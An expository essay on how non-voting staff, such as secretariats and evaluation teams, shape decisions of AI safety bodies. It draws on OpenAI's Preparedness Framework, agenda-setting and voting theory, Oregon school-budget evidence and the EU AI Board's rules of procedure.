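# How non-voting technical staff shape the decisions of AI safety bodies

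## Who prepares a decision and who makes it

Non-voting staff usually prepare decisions about the safety of AI systems, and a decision body makes them. The decision body may be a board, a committee, a panel or a single official, and only it has the formal authority to decide a matter or adopt a text. The staff run the secretariat, test the AI models, draft the papers and give advice. They may spend weeks on material that the members of the decision body consider for an afternoon. Political scientists and economists have long studied how much of the result is due to the staff, and AI provides new cases.

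Three kinds of decision-making body are common in AI safety. A regulator board consists of officials who answer to governments. The EU's AI Board, for example, has one representative from each member state, and staff of the European Commission's AI Office serve as its secretariat and attend without a vote. A laboratory safety committee judges models made by its members' employer. At OpenAI, evaluation staff report to a Safety Advisory Group made up of company leaders. An international panel adopts a shared account of the evidence. The United Nations' scientific panel on AI has 40 expert members and a secretariat of UN officials. Many such bodies seldom vote, and instead settle matters by consensus or by a chair's ruling. In a company, one person may make the final decision. "Non-voting" therefore covers anyone who works on a decision without formal authority over it.

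### One release decision, stage by stage

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's rulebook for models that might cause severe harm, is detailed enough to trace a decision about releasing a new AI model from start to finish. Parts of it may already be out of date. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported in August 2026 that the company was rewriting the framework after its model Astra neared a critical threshold for cyber capability. The order of the steps is still a fair guide to who drafts such a decision.

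Someone first has to decide whether a matter comes before the body. The framework applies to any deployment with a plausible chance of reaching a dangerous level of capability, unless an existing report already covers the risks. If it is unclear whether a deployment is covered, the Safety Advisory Group makes the final decision. But the Group can rule only on doubtful cases that somebody brings to it, and the staff who build and test the model are best placed to notice them. On a regulator board or an international panel, the secretariat and the chair usually decide which matters are considered when they draw up the agenda.

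Staff then choose the capability evaluations, which are tests of what an AI model can do, used to judge whether it is dangerous. At OpenAI, the evaluation team writes these tests or adopts existing ones, while the Advisory Group approves the threat models behind them, which describe how an ability could lead to severe harm. The results go into a Capabilities Report with "any noteworthy observations that should affect interpretation of the results", and whoever compiles the report decides what is noteworthy. A separate Safeguards Report describes the protections, how well they work, the remaining risk and the limits of the information. The Group may ask outside experts for their opinion, which gives it some check on its own staff.

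The next step is drafting the options, and OpenAI did much of this before the model existed. When the Advisory Group reviews safeguards, OpenAI gives it three options. The Group can recommend deployment, ask for further evaluation, or find the safeguards insufficient and recommend different deployment conditions or stronger safeguards. None of these is a flat "do not release", although the framework's other rules keep a model of High capability unreleased until its safeguards are sufficient. The company also wants the Group's further demands to be "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible". In a body without such a rulebook, staff often write the options for each decision in an options paper, which may also recommend one of them.

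The question the Advisory Group answers was also written before the model existed. The Group judges whether safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, which the framework defines as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or economic losses in the hundreds of billions of dollars. A member who fears an accident that would kill fifty people cannot express that fear in answering this question; OpenAI leaves smaller harms to other parts of its safety work. Whoever drafts the framework therefore determines what the Group is asked. The Group reviews proposed changes to the text, and the company's leadership decides on them. Elsewhere, a secretariat or the agency's own scientists commonly write the question.

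At OpenAI, the chief executive or a designee decides, without a vote, whether to release the model and accept the remaining risk. The board of directors can reverse that decision. The company then documents the reports that went to the Advisory Group and the Group's reasoning. For major releases, it also publishes an account of its tests, with redactions where it sees a need. Staff normally write these records, which can affect later decisions. The framework exempts a deployment from review if an existing Safeguards Report addresses its risks, so what staff wrote about the last model can determine whether the next one is reviewed at all.

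OpenAI has since moved some of this scrutiny earlier. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) calls for structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. Ideally, this documentation would be a safety case, a structured, evidence-based argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) sets out separate safeguards for research, internal deployment and external deployment. With more checkpoints, more people write more documents.

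### Agenda control

Agenda control is power over which matters, options, questions and evidence reach a decision body, and in what order. Its bluntest form, gatekeeping, keeps a matter from being decided at all. Gatekeeping is hard to study because decisions that are never made leave few traces. Ripoll Servent and Busby (2013), in *Agency and influence inside the EU institutions*, complained that research on the EU had concentrated on problems that ended in a solution and had generally overlooked issues that someone kept off the agenda. They urged researchers to study the experts, parliamentary assistants and seconded national officials who help to "pre-cook" decisions behind the scenes. By controlling information, these people help to define the problem and the range of possible solutions.

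Agenda control differs from expertise, persuasion and formal authority. A toxicologist can know more than anyone else in the building and have no say in what the board reads, while a clerk who knows no toxicology can leave her report off the agenda. Persuasion changes what members believe or want by giving them reasons, which they can question. Formal authority is the right to decide. The effect of agenda control is the difference in the result when members arrive with the same knowledge and preferences and only the material put before them changes.

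The line is less clear when staff select the evidence, because a selective summary alters beliefs much as an argument does. The two still differ in practice, because nobody can respond to a finding they never saw. Staff seldom have threats to make. They mostly have influence, which Ripoll Servent and Busby, following the political scientists Peter Bachrach and Morton Baratz, define as the capacity to change someone's course of action without threatening them.

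### Formal and real authority

The German sociologist Max Weber gave the classic account of how officials gain power over the people they serve. In *Bureaucracy*, written early in the twentieth century, he argued that the political master is always "a dilettante facing the expert", whether that master is a parliament, an elected president or an absolute king. Officials widen this gap in knowledge by keeping what they know secret, and they prefer a poorly informed parliament so long as its ignorance suits them. When Frederick the Great of Prussia issued decrees to abolish serfdom, his officials ignored them.

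Weber added that an absolute monarch is in some ways weaker than a constitutional one, because he depends on his officials alone for information, while public criticism helps a constitutional monarch control his experts. A laboratory safety committee is closer to the absolute monarch's position, since most of what it knows about an unreleased model comes from people inside the same company.

The same essay strongly qualifies this argument. Weber argued that being indispensable does not confer power, since otherwise slaves would have ruled every economy that depended on them. An administration works for whoever controls it, so an occupying army need only replace the top officials. Rulers can also replace awkward subordinates, because others are always waiting for promotion, and they learned to defend themselves by having experts check one another in councils. But *Bureaucracy* also describes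 the Russian czar, whose ministries bombarded one another with long memoranda that he was helpless to judge. Rival experts protect a decision body only if its members can tell who is right. Weber also held that private businesses know more about their own field than officials do. This matters particularly for AI regulators, whose staff may know far more than their board and still depend on the laboratories for their facts.

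Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, built a mathematical model of when knowledge gives someone control over decisions. They distinguish formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over decisions. In the model, a principal has formal authority and an agent recommends a project to her. Each works to learn the payoffs of the possible projects.

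- With probability E the principal learns everything and picks her own favourite.
- With probability 1 − E she learns nothing. If the agent has become informed, which happens with probability e, she accepts his proposal, because choosing blindly might turn out worse.
- If neither has learned anything, no project goes ahead.

The agent therefore has real authority with probability (1 − E) × e. How much the principal loses as a result depends on congruence, α, which in the simplest version of the model is the probability that both prefer the same project.

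In an invented example, the principal is informed in 20% of cases and the agent in 90%, and they prefer the same project 75% of the time. The agent then has real authority in 0.8 × 0.9 = 72% of cases, but the outcome differs from what a fully informed principal would have chosen in only a quarter of those, or 18% of all cases. Counting every case in which an uninformed principal approves the agent's recommendation would therefore overstate the agent's effect on the direction of decisions fourfold.

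Without the agent, the principal would work harder to inform herself. If she didn't, she would have no project in that 72% of cases. In the model, she keeps learning until the benefit of learning a little more, (1 − αe)B, no longer exceeds the effort it takes, where B is her gain from her best project. With these numbers, 1 − αe is 0.325 with the agent and 1 without, so looking into matters herself is about three times as valuable without the agent, and it is rational for her to know less when she has capable staff.

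Aghion and Tirole also say that subordinates gain real authority, without any change in formal authority, when their superiors are overloaded, when a decision is urgent, or when several superiors must agree before they can intervene. They note that company directors who wait for the annual report before getting involved usually have to approve it. Frequent model releases could put a safety committee in the same position. In Aghion and Tirole's model, a subordinate who wants very different things from the principal may also do better by withholding information that would help the principal investigate, since an informed principal can overrule him.

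One assumption in the model, that ignorance on both sides leads to inaction, fits AI companies poorly. At a company with a launch date, the status quo (what happens if the decision body adopts nothing) may be that the release goes ahead. Under the 2025 framework, OpenAI's leadership can decide without the Advisory Group, so the Group cannot stop a release by staying silent.

### Staff in layers

Principal and agent are roles, and one group can play both. In Aghion and Tirole's example, shareholders have little control over the board, top executives may dominate it, and the executives often rubber-stamp what the divisions propose. At OpenAI, the chain runs from the evaluation team to the Advisory Group, then to the leadership, with the board of directors above. The Group receives the evaluators' reports but does not make the final decision. The leadership can appoint the Group's members for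 one-year terms and reject their recommendations, and OpenAI states that the Group cannot "filibuster".

So staff can have great influence at one layer and none at the next. An evaluation team might in practice determine what the Advisory Group believes about a model, and the chief executive might release it anyway. The *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), an assessment of AI developers by the nonprofit Future of Life Institute, recommends that OpenAI remove its leadership's ability to override the Group. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, this would move formal authority down a layer. Their model predicts that the Group would then work harder to inform itself, and that the leadership would lose control and have less reason to study the matter.

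Superiors also choose who prepares their decisions. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, relayed a *Financial Times* report that in July 2026 OpenAI had disbanded the team that assessed catastrophic risks from its models. OpenAI says the team still exists. Either way, a team whose existence depends on the people it reports to has a motive to anticipate what they want.

### What would show that staff made a difference

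To assess staff influence, we need to know when a decision would have been different if other staff, or none, had prepared it. Rates of agreement cannot settle this. A board that follows its staff nine times in ten may be deferring to them, but the staff may equally have guessed what the board wanted, or both may have read the same facts in the same way. Studying staff directly could help separate these explanations, but there is little such research. In *Understanding the Role of Political Staff and Parliamentary Administrations*, Brandsma and Högenauer (2026) describe parliamentary staff who broker information, give advice and prepare compromises, and call them a significantly understudied group.

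A single case, even a consequential one, is limited evidence of how staff shape decisions. In *Path to Astra* (September 2026), OpenAI announced that Astra was its first model to meet the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. The company had earlier thought only that Astra might reach that level, and it changed its assessment after gathering more evidence and running more evaluations. Under the 2025 framework, a Critical model needs safeguards during development as well as before release, so the designation changed which rules applied. This is good evidence that test results matter, but it does not show whether a different team would have given the same model the same designation, because Astra had only one developer.

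Comparing many bodies gives better evidence. *The Bureaucracy and the Policy Agenda* (2018) covers 98 Danish municipalities over seven years. Where administrative professionals made up a larger share of the bureaucracy, the local council's agenda was larger and more diverse. This link was weaker where elected representatives were more involved in policymaking. The finding fits the idea that the make-up of the staff changes what a council takes up, but doesn't prove it, because a municipality with more to deal with may hire more professionals. A longer agenda also need not lead to different decisions. A cleaner test changes the order of votes or the choice of proposals while keeping the members and their preferences the same. Theorists can do this on paper, and experimenters can do it in a laboratory.

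## How the order of votes and the choice of proposal change the result

Suppose a committee of three must choose between releasing an AI model (A), releasing it to a restricted group of users (B) and delaying it (C). From best to worst, the members rank the options as follows:

- Member 1: A, B, C
- Member 2: B, C, A
- Member 3: C, A, B

Members 1 and 3 vote for A over B, members 1 and 2 vote for B over C, and members 2 and 3 vote for C over A. Each member ranks the options consistently, but every option loses to one of the others by two votes to one, so the committee has no favourite. Voting theorists call this pattern a cycle.

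A committee with three options commonly votes on two first, then votes between the winner and the third. Whoever draws up the agenda chooses among three possible orders by deciding which two options come first.

| First vote | Winner | Second vote | Final result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A against B | A | A against C | C |
| B against C | B | B against A | A |
| C against A | C | C against B | B |

The option that enters last always wins. A secretary who knows the three rankings can therefore pick the result by deciding which option enters last, without having a vote, hiding facts or changing anyone's mind.

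Members can defend themselves by looking ahead. Suppose A faces B first, and the winner faces C. Member 1 prefers A to B, but she can see that A would lose to C, which she likes least, while B would beat C. She does better to vote for B, which then wins. Theorists call this strategic voting, as opposed to sincere voting, in which each member backs whichever of the two options on the table she prefers. If everyone votes strategically, the order still decides the result, but the winner is the option that would beat the last one rather than the last one itself, so a secretary who wants B now puts C at the end.

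Members can also look ahead only if they know which options are coming. Feld, Grofman and Miller (1989) point out in *Limits on Agenda Control in Spatial Voting Games* that members have little choice but to vote sincerely if the person in charge reveals each new option only after the previous vote.

Committees often divide a question instead of voting on options in pairs. Assume each member votes for the side that contains their favourite option. If the chair first asks whether to release the model in any form, members 1 and 2 say yes, and A then beats B. If the chair first asks whether to give the model a full release, members 2 and 3 say no, and B then beats C. If the chair first asks whether to adopt the compromise, B, members 1 and 3 say no, and C then beats A. Three reasonable-sounding opening questions thus lead the same members, with the same views, to three different results. Ordeshook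 and Schwartz (1987), in *Agendas and the Control of Political Outcomes*, criticised earlier theorists for studying only agendas that pair off options. They showed that agendas have more influence over the result, even when members vote strategically, once theorists include all the types of agenda that parliamentary practice permits.

These results depend on the cycle, which depends on member 3 ranking delay first and restricted release last. She might do so because she thinks a restricted release gives false reassurance. If she cared only about strictness, she would rank the options C, B, A, and B would beat both A and C. B would then win in any order if members voted sincerely. When members differ only over how much of one thing they want, such as strictness, the middle member's favourite beats every other option. Such cycles seem to be rare in real committees, although some may go unnoticed.

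### Decisions with more than one dimension

A release decision may have to settle both how tightly a developer restricts access and how much more testing it does. Theorists plot such packages on a map with one axis for each quantity. Each member has an ideal point on the map and, in the simplest version, prefers whichever of two packages lies closer to it. McKelvey (1976), in *Intransitivities in multidimensional voting models and some implications for agenda control*, proved that a series of majority votes can lead from any package to any other and back again, unless one package is unbeaten, which requires a very unlikely arrangement of ideal points.

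Suppose three members vote on packages described by two numbers from 0 to 100, the first for the strictness of access controls and the second for the amount of extra testing. The members' ideal points are (40, 40), (60, 40) and (50, 60), and the current rules are at (50, 47), near the middle of the group. The secretariat offers three changes, one after another.

| Package | Distance from member 1's ideal | From member 2's | From member 3's | Members in favour |
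|---|---|---|---|---|
| (50, 47), rules now in force | 12.2 | 12.2 | 13.0 | |
| (50, 34) | 11.7 | 11.7 | 26.0 | 1 and 2 |
| (30, 44) | 10.8 | 30.3 | 25.6 | 1 and 3 |
| (74, 66) | 42.8 | 29.5 | 24.7 | 2 and 3 |

In each vote, two members gain less than a point each, while the third loses at least 13. After three votes, all three are much further from what they want than at the start. *General Conditions for Global Intransitivities in Formal Voting Models* (McKelvey, 1979) extended the theorem to a far wider range of preferences, requiring only that they be continuous and that no two members' preferences coincide locally. McKelvey noted that an agenda can then reach virtually any outcome, even if there is another that every member prefers.

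Such an agenda works only under demanding conditions, which Feld and colleagues list. The agenda setter must know everyone's preferences and be free to put as many options to a vote as necessary, however different from one another. Members must vote sincerely and be willing to back a package that they find only slightly better than the last. The status quo must enter the voting first.

The last condition matters most in ordinary meetings. Parliamentary procedure in the English-speaking tradition normally puts the status quo last, so the final vote is between the surviving proposal and no change. In the example, all three members would reject (74, 66) in that vote and keep the existing rules. Under this procedure, the setter can do no better than to propose only her favourite among the packages that beat the status quo.

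Feld and colleagues also calculated how far an agenda can move a committee's decision when the procedure is looser. They draw every line across the map that leaves no more than half the ideal points on either side. The smallest circle that all these lines cross or touch is called the "yolk", and its centre is treated as the middle of the committee. If the yolk's radius is r, one vote can move the result at most 2r further from that centre. In the example r is about 6.2, so three votes can move the result at most about 37 points further away. If members know the whole agenda in advance and vote strategically, the limit is 4r in total, however many votes they take.

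Moving towards the centre is much easier, since a committee can reach any package closer to the centre than the present one in at most two votes. To move outward, the setter needs a long agenda whose proposals swing from one side of the map to the other, as in the table, and members may refuse to consider such large changes. Feld and colleagues considered a case with a yolk of radius 1 and a rule that no proposal may lie more than 6 from the status quo. The rule cuts the possible outward step to less than a third of its usual maximum at a distance of 10 from the centre, and to a tenth at a distance of 30. They expect the yolk to be small in most committees compared with the spread of members' views. If they are right, a secretariat can steer the outcome a fair amount near the middle of those views but has little chance of taking the committee to an extreme.

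Shepsle (1979) argued in *Institutional Arrangements and Equilibrium in Multidimensional Voting Models* that results can also be stable because committees often vote on one dimension at a time. In the example, the members would settle on the middle position for access, 50, and then the middle position for testing, 40, and no further vote on either would change the result. This removes the cycle, but someone still has to choose the dimensions. Suppose the secretariat instead asks how heavy the requirements should be in total, and then how to divide them between access and testing. The middle positions on those two questions give 50 for both access and testing, so the developer must do more testing even though no member has changed her mind.

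### A proposal that members can only accept or reject

Safety bodies rarely hold a long series of votes. More often, staff bring a single recommendation. *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo* (Romer and Rosenthal, 1978) analyzes what happens when one party writes the only proposal and everyone else must accept or reject it. The paper is about local spending, where the proposer might be a school superintendent who sincerely believes that more money for schools is worthwhile.

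The same argument applies to a scale of strictness from 0 to 100. Suppose three members want 30, 50 and 70, and each prefers whichever option is closer to her ideal. The staff member who writes the proposal wants 90. A proposal needs two votes, so it must win the vote of the middle member, who wants 50.

Suppose the status quo is 20. The middle member's ideal is 50, so she prefers anything between 20 and 80 to the status quo. She is indifferent between 20 and 80, and Romer and Rosenthal assume that an indifferent voter votes yes. The member at 70 also prefers 80 to 20, so the proposer asks for 80 and gets it. In general, if the middle member's ideal is m and the status quo q lies below it, the strictest proposal that can pass is 2m − q. The proposer asks for that or her own ideal, whichever is lower.

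| Status quo | What the middle member will accept | What a proposer who wants 90 does | Result if members can amend freely |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 to 100 | proposes 90 | 50 |
| 20 | 20 to 80 | proposes 80 | 50 |
| 45 | 45 to 55 | proposes 55 | 50 |
| 60 | 40 to 60 | proposes nothing | 50, if the matter comes up |

A stricter status quo leads to a laxer rule. Raising the status quo from 20 to 45 lowers the rule that passes from 80 to 55, because voting no would leave the middle member closer to her ideal. When the status quo is 20, the proposer takes the whole gain. The middle member is no better off, because the rule goes from 30 points laxer than her ideal to 30 points stricter.

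Romer and Rosenthal give the example of a highway department that wants to replace a bridge. If replacement is worthwhile at all, the right size for the new bridge shouldn't depend on how bad the old one is. But a department that controls the proposal can get a more expensive bridge approved when the old one is worse. If the old bridge is bad enough, voters approve a sum that all of them consider too high. The example also shows the risk of relying too heavily on the middle member. When voters' preferences are less symmetrical than on the strictness scale, a different voter can become decisive as the status quo changes.

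Reformers wanted laws that end a government programme's funding unless legislators renew it, in order to cut waste. Romer and Rosenthal expected these laws to strengthen the agencies, since a legislature that is unwilling to let a programme end will accept a large budget for it. An AI safety rule with an expiry date could give the same advantage to whoever drafts its renewal.

The proposer loses this advantage if any member can move an amendment. Someone will then propose 50, which beats every other point on the line. Neither the proposer's wishes nor the status quo then affects the result, provided the matter reaches the committee.

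With the status quo at 60, a proposer who wants 90 does best to keep the matter off the agenda. No majority will vote to go above 60, and if the subject comes up, members may bring the rule down to 50. Denzau and Mackay (1983), in *Gatekeeping and Monopoly Power of Committees*, analysed this choice for legislative committees that can hold back a bill but cannot stop the full chamber from amending it once it is out. Such a committee weighs the status quo against what it expects the chamber to do. Here gatekeeping keeps strictness ten points above what a majority wants without a vote, but only if members have no other way to raise the subject.

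Gatekeeping can also leave everybody worse off. Suppose a rule now stands at 95, the middle member wants 50 and the gatekeeper wants 80. If she lets the matter through, members will amend the rule to 50, which is 30 points from her ideal, so she keeps it at 95, which is only 15 points away. Yet both she and the middle member would prefer 70 to 95. If she had a veto over the final text instead, the members could offer her 70 and she would accept. In *Gatekeeping*, Crombez and co-authors reach the same conclusion from a more general comparison. They find that a veto serves the parties better than a right to keep the matter closed, and they ask why any body would choose the latter for itself. Non-voting staff rarely have a veto, but they can often keep a matter from reaching the members.

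Legislatures have formal rules on who proposes, who amends and who vetoes, and in what order. *The Institutional Foundations of Committee Power* (Shepsle and Weingast, 1987) traces the power of committees in the US Congress to these rules. It gives surprising weight to the last stage, in which a conference settles the differences between the two chambers' texts. Committees can then adjust a bill after the full chamber has amended it. Staff who tidy up a text after a meeting may have a weaker version of the same power if nobody checks the final wording.

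In the basic model, everyone knows what will happen if the proposal fails. *Monopoly Agenda Control and Asymmetric Information* (Banks, 1990) analyses the case where only the proposer knows, so members must treat the proposal as a clue. Suppose they cannot tell whether rejecting a new rule would leave strictness at 20 or at 45. If they believe it is 20, they will accept 80; if they believe it is 45, they will accept no more than 55. A proposer who wants 90 would like them to believe it is 20, and sensible members will allow for that. Evaluation staff may well know better than a committee what an unrestricted release would lead to, so they can affect both the proposal and the members' estimate of the alternative. The second effect belongs with the selection of evidence.

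### School budgets in Oregon

Oregon's school budget votes gave researchers an unusually good test. Local school officials proposed a budget, and voters could only approve or reject it. If they rejected it, the district fell back on an amount set by state law. Romer and Rosenthal explained that this amount depended on a base related to the district's spending in 1916, and that the base grew by 6% a year. Some districts had a large base and others had none. By 1971 the base had grown nearly 25-fold, but a district that started with zero still had a fallback of zero. Officials could not change the fallback, and it had little to do with what voters wanted by then.

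If officials used the fallback as a threat, a low fallback should lead to a high budget, whereas it shouldn't affect spending if voters got what the middle voter wanted. *If at First You Don't Succeed* (Ladha, Romer and Rosenthal, 1982) summarised earlier statistical work, in which models that took account of the fallback explained spending significantly better than models based only on the middle voter's wishes. The threat was strongest where the fallback was too small to keep the schools open. Voters occasionally rejected the proposed budget anyway, and some districts closed their schools for months.

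However, the simplest version of the model wrongly predicts that proposers will win narrowly every time, because it assumes they know exactly what voters will accept and ask for just that. Ladha and colleagues studied 111 districts that held budget votes in 1971, and in 42 of them the first proposal lost. Twenty-five of these districts passed a budget on the second attempt, 13 on the third and four on the fourth. Some of the defeats may have been deliberate, since a proposer who can try again may start high and come down. But the earlier work also suggested that proposers misjudged turnout or what voters wanted, and Ladha and colleagues found no sign that officials learned from a lost vote.

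Many voters also did not realise how much their district received in state grants. They underestimated how much the schools would have if the budget was voted down, so officials could get larger budgets approved. On the strictness scale, members who think the status quo is 20 when it is really 35 will accept 80, although they would accept nothing above 65 if they knew.

The clearest evidence comes from a change in Oregon law that, from 1987 to 1990, guaranteed districts at least the previous year's budget in dollars if voters rejected a new one. Corcoran, Romer and Rosenthal, in *The twilight of the setter?*, found that this "safety net" sharply limited officials' ability to use the fallback as a threat. As the model predicts, officials still wrote the only proposal but lost much of their advantage, because voters had less to lose by rejecting it. Comparing one period with another is weaker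 evidence than an experiment, since other things in Oregon may have changed in those years.

School officials who controlled the proposal differed in how far they used that control. *Political Markets, Property Tax Referenda, and Local School Spending*, which covers Oregon votes between 1981 and 1986, describes large districts that used low fallbacks to obtain more spending than voters wanted. Romer, Rosenthal and Munley studied 544 districts in New York State in 1975–76 and also found that large districts acted more like organisations seeking the biggest possible budget, while proposals in small districts stayed closer to what the middle voter wanted. Perhaps officials in small districts share their neighbours' views, or know they will have to face them after the vote.

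Nobody has comparable data for AI safety bodies. The Oregon votes were public, frequent and about dollar amounts. Voters could not amend the proposals, whereas a committee of a dozen people can ask questions and send a paper back.

### A flying club and laboratory committees

Plott and Levine (1978) began *A Model of Agenda Influence on Committee Decisions* with their own flying club, which had to decide how many aircraft to have and of which types. Earlier meetings had cut the possibilities from hundreds of thousands to a few hundred, but members still disagreed strongly about those that remained. The club was to decide by majority vote at a single meeting. Plott and Levine had their own preferences about the fleet and a chance to influence the result by shaping the agenda.

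A meeting can't vote on a few hundred fleets in pairs, so somebody has to break the choice into a handful of questions, such as how many aircraft to buy or whether to include a larger type. As the three-member committee showed, the vote on the first question can eliminate an option that would have won if a different question had come first. Plott and Levine concluded that controlling the agenda alone can be enough to control a group's decision, but only "within a range of circumstances". They said they did not yet know the limits of that range or exactly why the influence works.

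The club's decision involved real money and strong opinions, which makes it more interesting than a classroom exercise. But the club met only once, so there is no decision by the same members under a different agenda to compare it with. The people who designed the agenda also reported on its effect.

Laboratory experiments avoid this difficulty because researchers can pay participants according to the outcome, and so know what each of them wants. *Bureaucratic Agenda Control* (Eavey and Miller, 1983) used experiments to test the claim that an agency with sole control of the agenda can impose its favourite among the options that beat the status quo. It found that sole control let the proposer bargain with the voting body, but not dictate the result.

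This casts doubt on the strictness of 80 in the second row of the table. At 80 the middle member gains nothing by saying yes, and a real person may well reject an offer that gives everything to the other side, or hold out for a better one. A result between 50 and 80 would fit Eavey and Miller's finding. Their bargaining proposer still has more influence than the middle-voter theory predicts, so the experiments suggest that agenda control has a smaller effect than predicted, but still has one.

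Eavey (1987), in *Bureaucratic Competition and Agenda Control*, tested whether competition from a second proposer would limit the first's power in three-person committees, and found that merely duplicating a bureau's functions was not sufficient. One theoretical reason is that two proposers who both want 90 have no reason to undercut each other, since each is content when the other's proposal of 80 passes. A second proposer who wanted 10 would benefit from offering the middle member something nearer 50. A safety committee that hires a second evaluation team with the same background and hopes for the result may therefore gain less than it expects.

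### What carries over to staff without a vote

None of these models requires the agenda setter to have a vote. The school superintendent's power came from writing the budget, and a vote among thousands would have added almost nothing to it. A vote is worth more in a small committee, but the arguments about order and proposals still hold without one.

Whether members can change what staff propose matters much more. In many safety bodies they can. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, for instance, may ask for more evaluation or stronger safeguards instead of accepting a plan. The take-it-or-leave-it model applies only where members lack this right or do not use it.

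Members may not use their right to amend, because amending takes effort. In the earlier example, the status quo is 20 and the middle member prefers 50. Suppose she will draft an amendment and win support for it only if doing so brings the result more than 10 points closer to 50. She will let a proposal of 60 through but amend anything stricter. The proposer then gets 60, compared with 50 if amending took no effort and 80 if it were impossible. Once her threshold reaches 30 points, the right to amend makes no difference. Late papers, long technical annexes and a launch date all make amending harder. Members who can turn to an adviser of their own find it easier.

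A proposer has less influence in a body that works by consensus. If all three members must agree, the member who wants 30 becomes decisive. With a status quo of 20, she accepts nothing above 40, so a proposer who wants 90 gets 40 instead of 80. Staff who serve such a body must find wording that the most reluctant member will accept, though they may still choose among several acceptable versions.

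An official who decides alone cannot fall into a voting cycle if her preferences are consistent. In theory, the order in which staff present three options should then make no difference. She can still face a take-it-or-leave-it proposal, but she can usually tell her staff to prepare another, unless there is no time or she does not know that another exists. In either case, her choice depends on how the staff have written the options paper.

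The status quo determines whether a cautious drafter or one who wants a quick release has the advantage. If a model will go on sale unless the committee acts, the status quo is lax. Members who are worried about the model may then accept stricter conditions than they would have chosen, which helps a cautious drafter. If the model cannot be released until the committee approves it, the status quo is strict, which helps a drafter who wants a quick release. For example, with a strict status quo of 95, a middle member who prefers 50 will accept anything down to 5, so a drafter who wants a lax 10 can get it.

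Staff also need to know what members will accept. Oregon's officials had to guess the views of a whole electorate, and their first proposal failed in more than a third of the 111 districts. A secretariat that has worked with the same dozen people for years can call them to ask their views before it drafts a proposal, so the proposal is unlikely to be defeated in the meeting.

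## Calling meetings and admitting items: the EU AI Board and its secretariat

A proposal can pass or fail only after somebody has put it on an agenda. In 1962 Bachrach and Baratz, whose definition of influence Ripoll Servent and Busby adopted, published *Two Faces of Power*, which attacked the usual way of measuring power in political science. Researchers would pick out a town's important decisions and see who got their way. Robert Dahl had recently done this for New Haven, Connecticut, and found that different groups prevailed on different issues. Bachrach and Baratz replied that people also have power when they can confine public debate to matters that are harmless to them, and that a list of decisions cannot reveal this.

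Their example is a professor with a grievance about an old university policy. In his office he resolves to attack it at the next faculty meeting, but then he says nothing there. He may fear looking disloyal, or think that no colleague would support him, or expect the university's procedures to bury his proposal for good. Nobody outvotes him, and the minutes would not record his objection. His reasons still matter, because if he is right that he has no support, he would have lost the vote anyway, whereas if he is right about the procedures, they may have saved the policy.

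This ambiguity makes gatekeeping harder to study. Every organisation leaves many matters undecided, and critics objected that a researcher could call any of them suppressed. A convincing case needs evidence that somebody wanted to raise the matter, that something stopped them, and that the organisation would otherwise have acted. Bachrach and Baratz recommended starting with an organisation's established values and procedures and asking who benefits from them. This is fairly easy for the EU's AI Board, because its procedures are public.

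### What the AI Office does without a vote

Each of the Board's 27 members represents a member state. Its non-voting secretariat, the AI Office, is part of the European Commission, the EU's executive. The *Rules of Procedure of the European Artificial Intelligence Board* (2024) give the secretariat tasks at every stage of a decision.

| Stage | The AI Office | The members |
|---|---|---|
| Calling a meeting | convenes it in consultation with the Chair | the Chair or 14 members can require one |
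| Agenda | drafts it in consultation with the Chair | can suggest items; adopt the agenda and may change it |
| Papers | sends them at least seven days ahead, or three in urgent cases if the Chair agrees | can make statements before a vote |
| Sub-groups | proposes their terms of reference in consultation with the Chair, chairs them and provides their secretariat | adopt the terms of reference; may elect a co-chair |
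| Minutes | drafts them under the Chair's responsibility | can object or ask for changes |

For a physical meeting, members receive the date and the draft agenda 30 days ahead, but the papers may arrive only a week before. A representative who has to consult several ministries may have little time to write an amendment. The AI Office can limit each delegation at a physical meeting to two people, including the representative or an alternate, which leaves room for one expert. It may admit more if a member asks in writing and gives reasons. Outsiders who want the Board to take something up must send their letters to the Office, for the attention of the Chair.

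The sub-groups probably give the Office its best opportunity to shape the Board's decisions. Each one examines the issues set out in its terms of reference and reports to the Board. An issue outside every group's terms can still reach the Board, but without the preparatory work that would make it easy to act on.

The Chair, who represents a member state, is supposed to check the AI Office's influence over the agenda. Until now the chair has passed to a different country every six months, while the AI Office has remained the secretariat. The Board held ten meetings between September 2024 and November 2026, so each country that held the chair led about two. A government new to the chair can refuse a draft agenda, but it may not know what the Office left out.

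### How members can raise a matter themselves

Any member can suggest an item, and the AI Office and the Chair must "duly consider" it. If at least three member states make a reasoned request, the Office "should add" the item to the draft agenda. "Should" is weaker than the "shall" used in most of the rules, but a secretariat seems unlikely to defy three governments. Members can also change the agenda when the meeting opens. An item added then comes without papers, so members can discuss it but will find it harder to adopt a text.

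In practice, one member may be enough to bring an item before the Board. According to the minutes of the March 2025 meeting (European Commission, *AI Board meeting*, 2025), a single representative proposed a new sub-group to review the Board's rules of procedure. The Chair put the proposal on a list of decisions, several members supported it, and the Board agreed by consensus. Members also got technical standards onto the agenda for the next meeting. Several asked for longer consultation periods and more consultation of member states, which suggests they could complain but did not always feel they had enough time to influence a text.

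At the same meeting, the secretariats of two European Parliament committees asked to become observers. Members discussed the request and decided to "further analyse" it. The minutes give no reasons and do not name the speakers, so this may have been sensible caution or a polite way to avoid a decision. The Board also agreed that day that members who want the minutes to record a position must say so when they speak.

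The AI Office is thus unlikely to keep a matter off the agenda when several governments already care about it. It has more scope to keep off matters they have not heard of. Bachrach and Baratz's professor knew what his grievance was, whereas representatives cannot raise a new risk they do not know about. A government with few specialists of its own may depend heavily on briefings like the one the Office's safety team gave the Board in March 2025 on recent developments in AI.

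### Approval by silence

The Board can also adopt a text without meeting, through a written procedure. The AI Office sends members the document and sets a deadline of at least five working days. The text passes if a simple majority of all members (14 of 27) agrees, and members who don't reply count as agreeing. A formal vote at a meeting also requires 14 members, but only votes in favour count.

| For | Against | Silent or absent | Written procedure | Formal vote at a meeting |
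|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 13 | 0 | adopted | adopted |
| 13 | 0 | 14 | adopted | fails |
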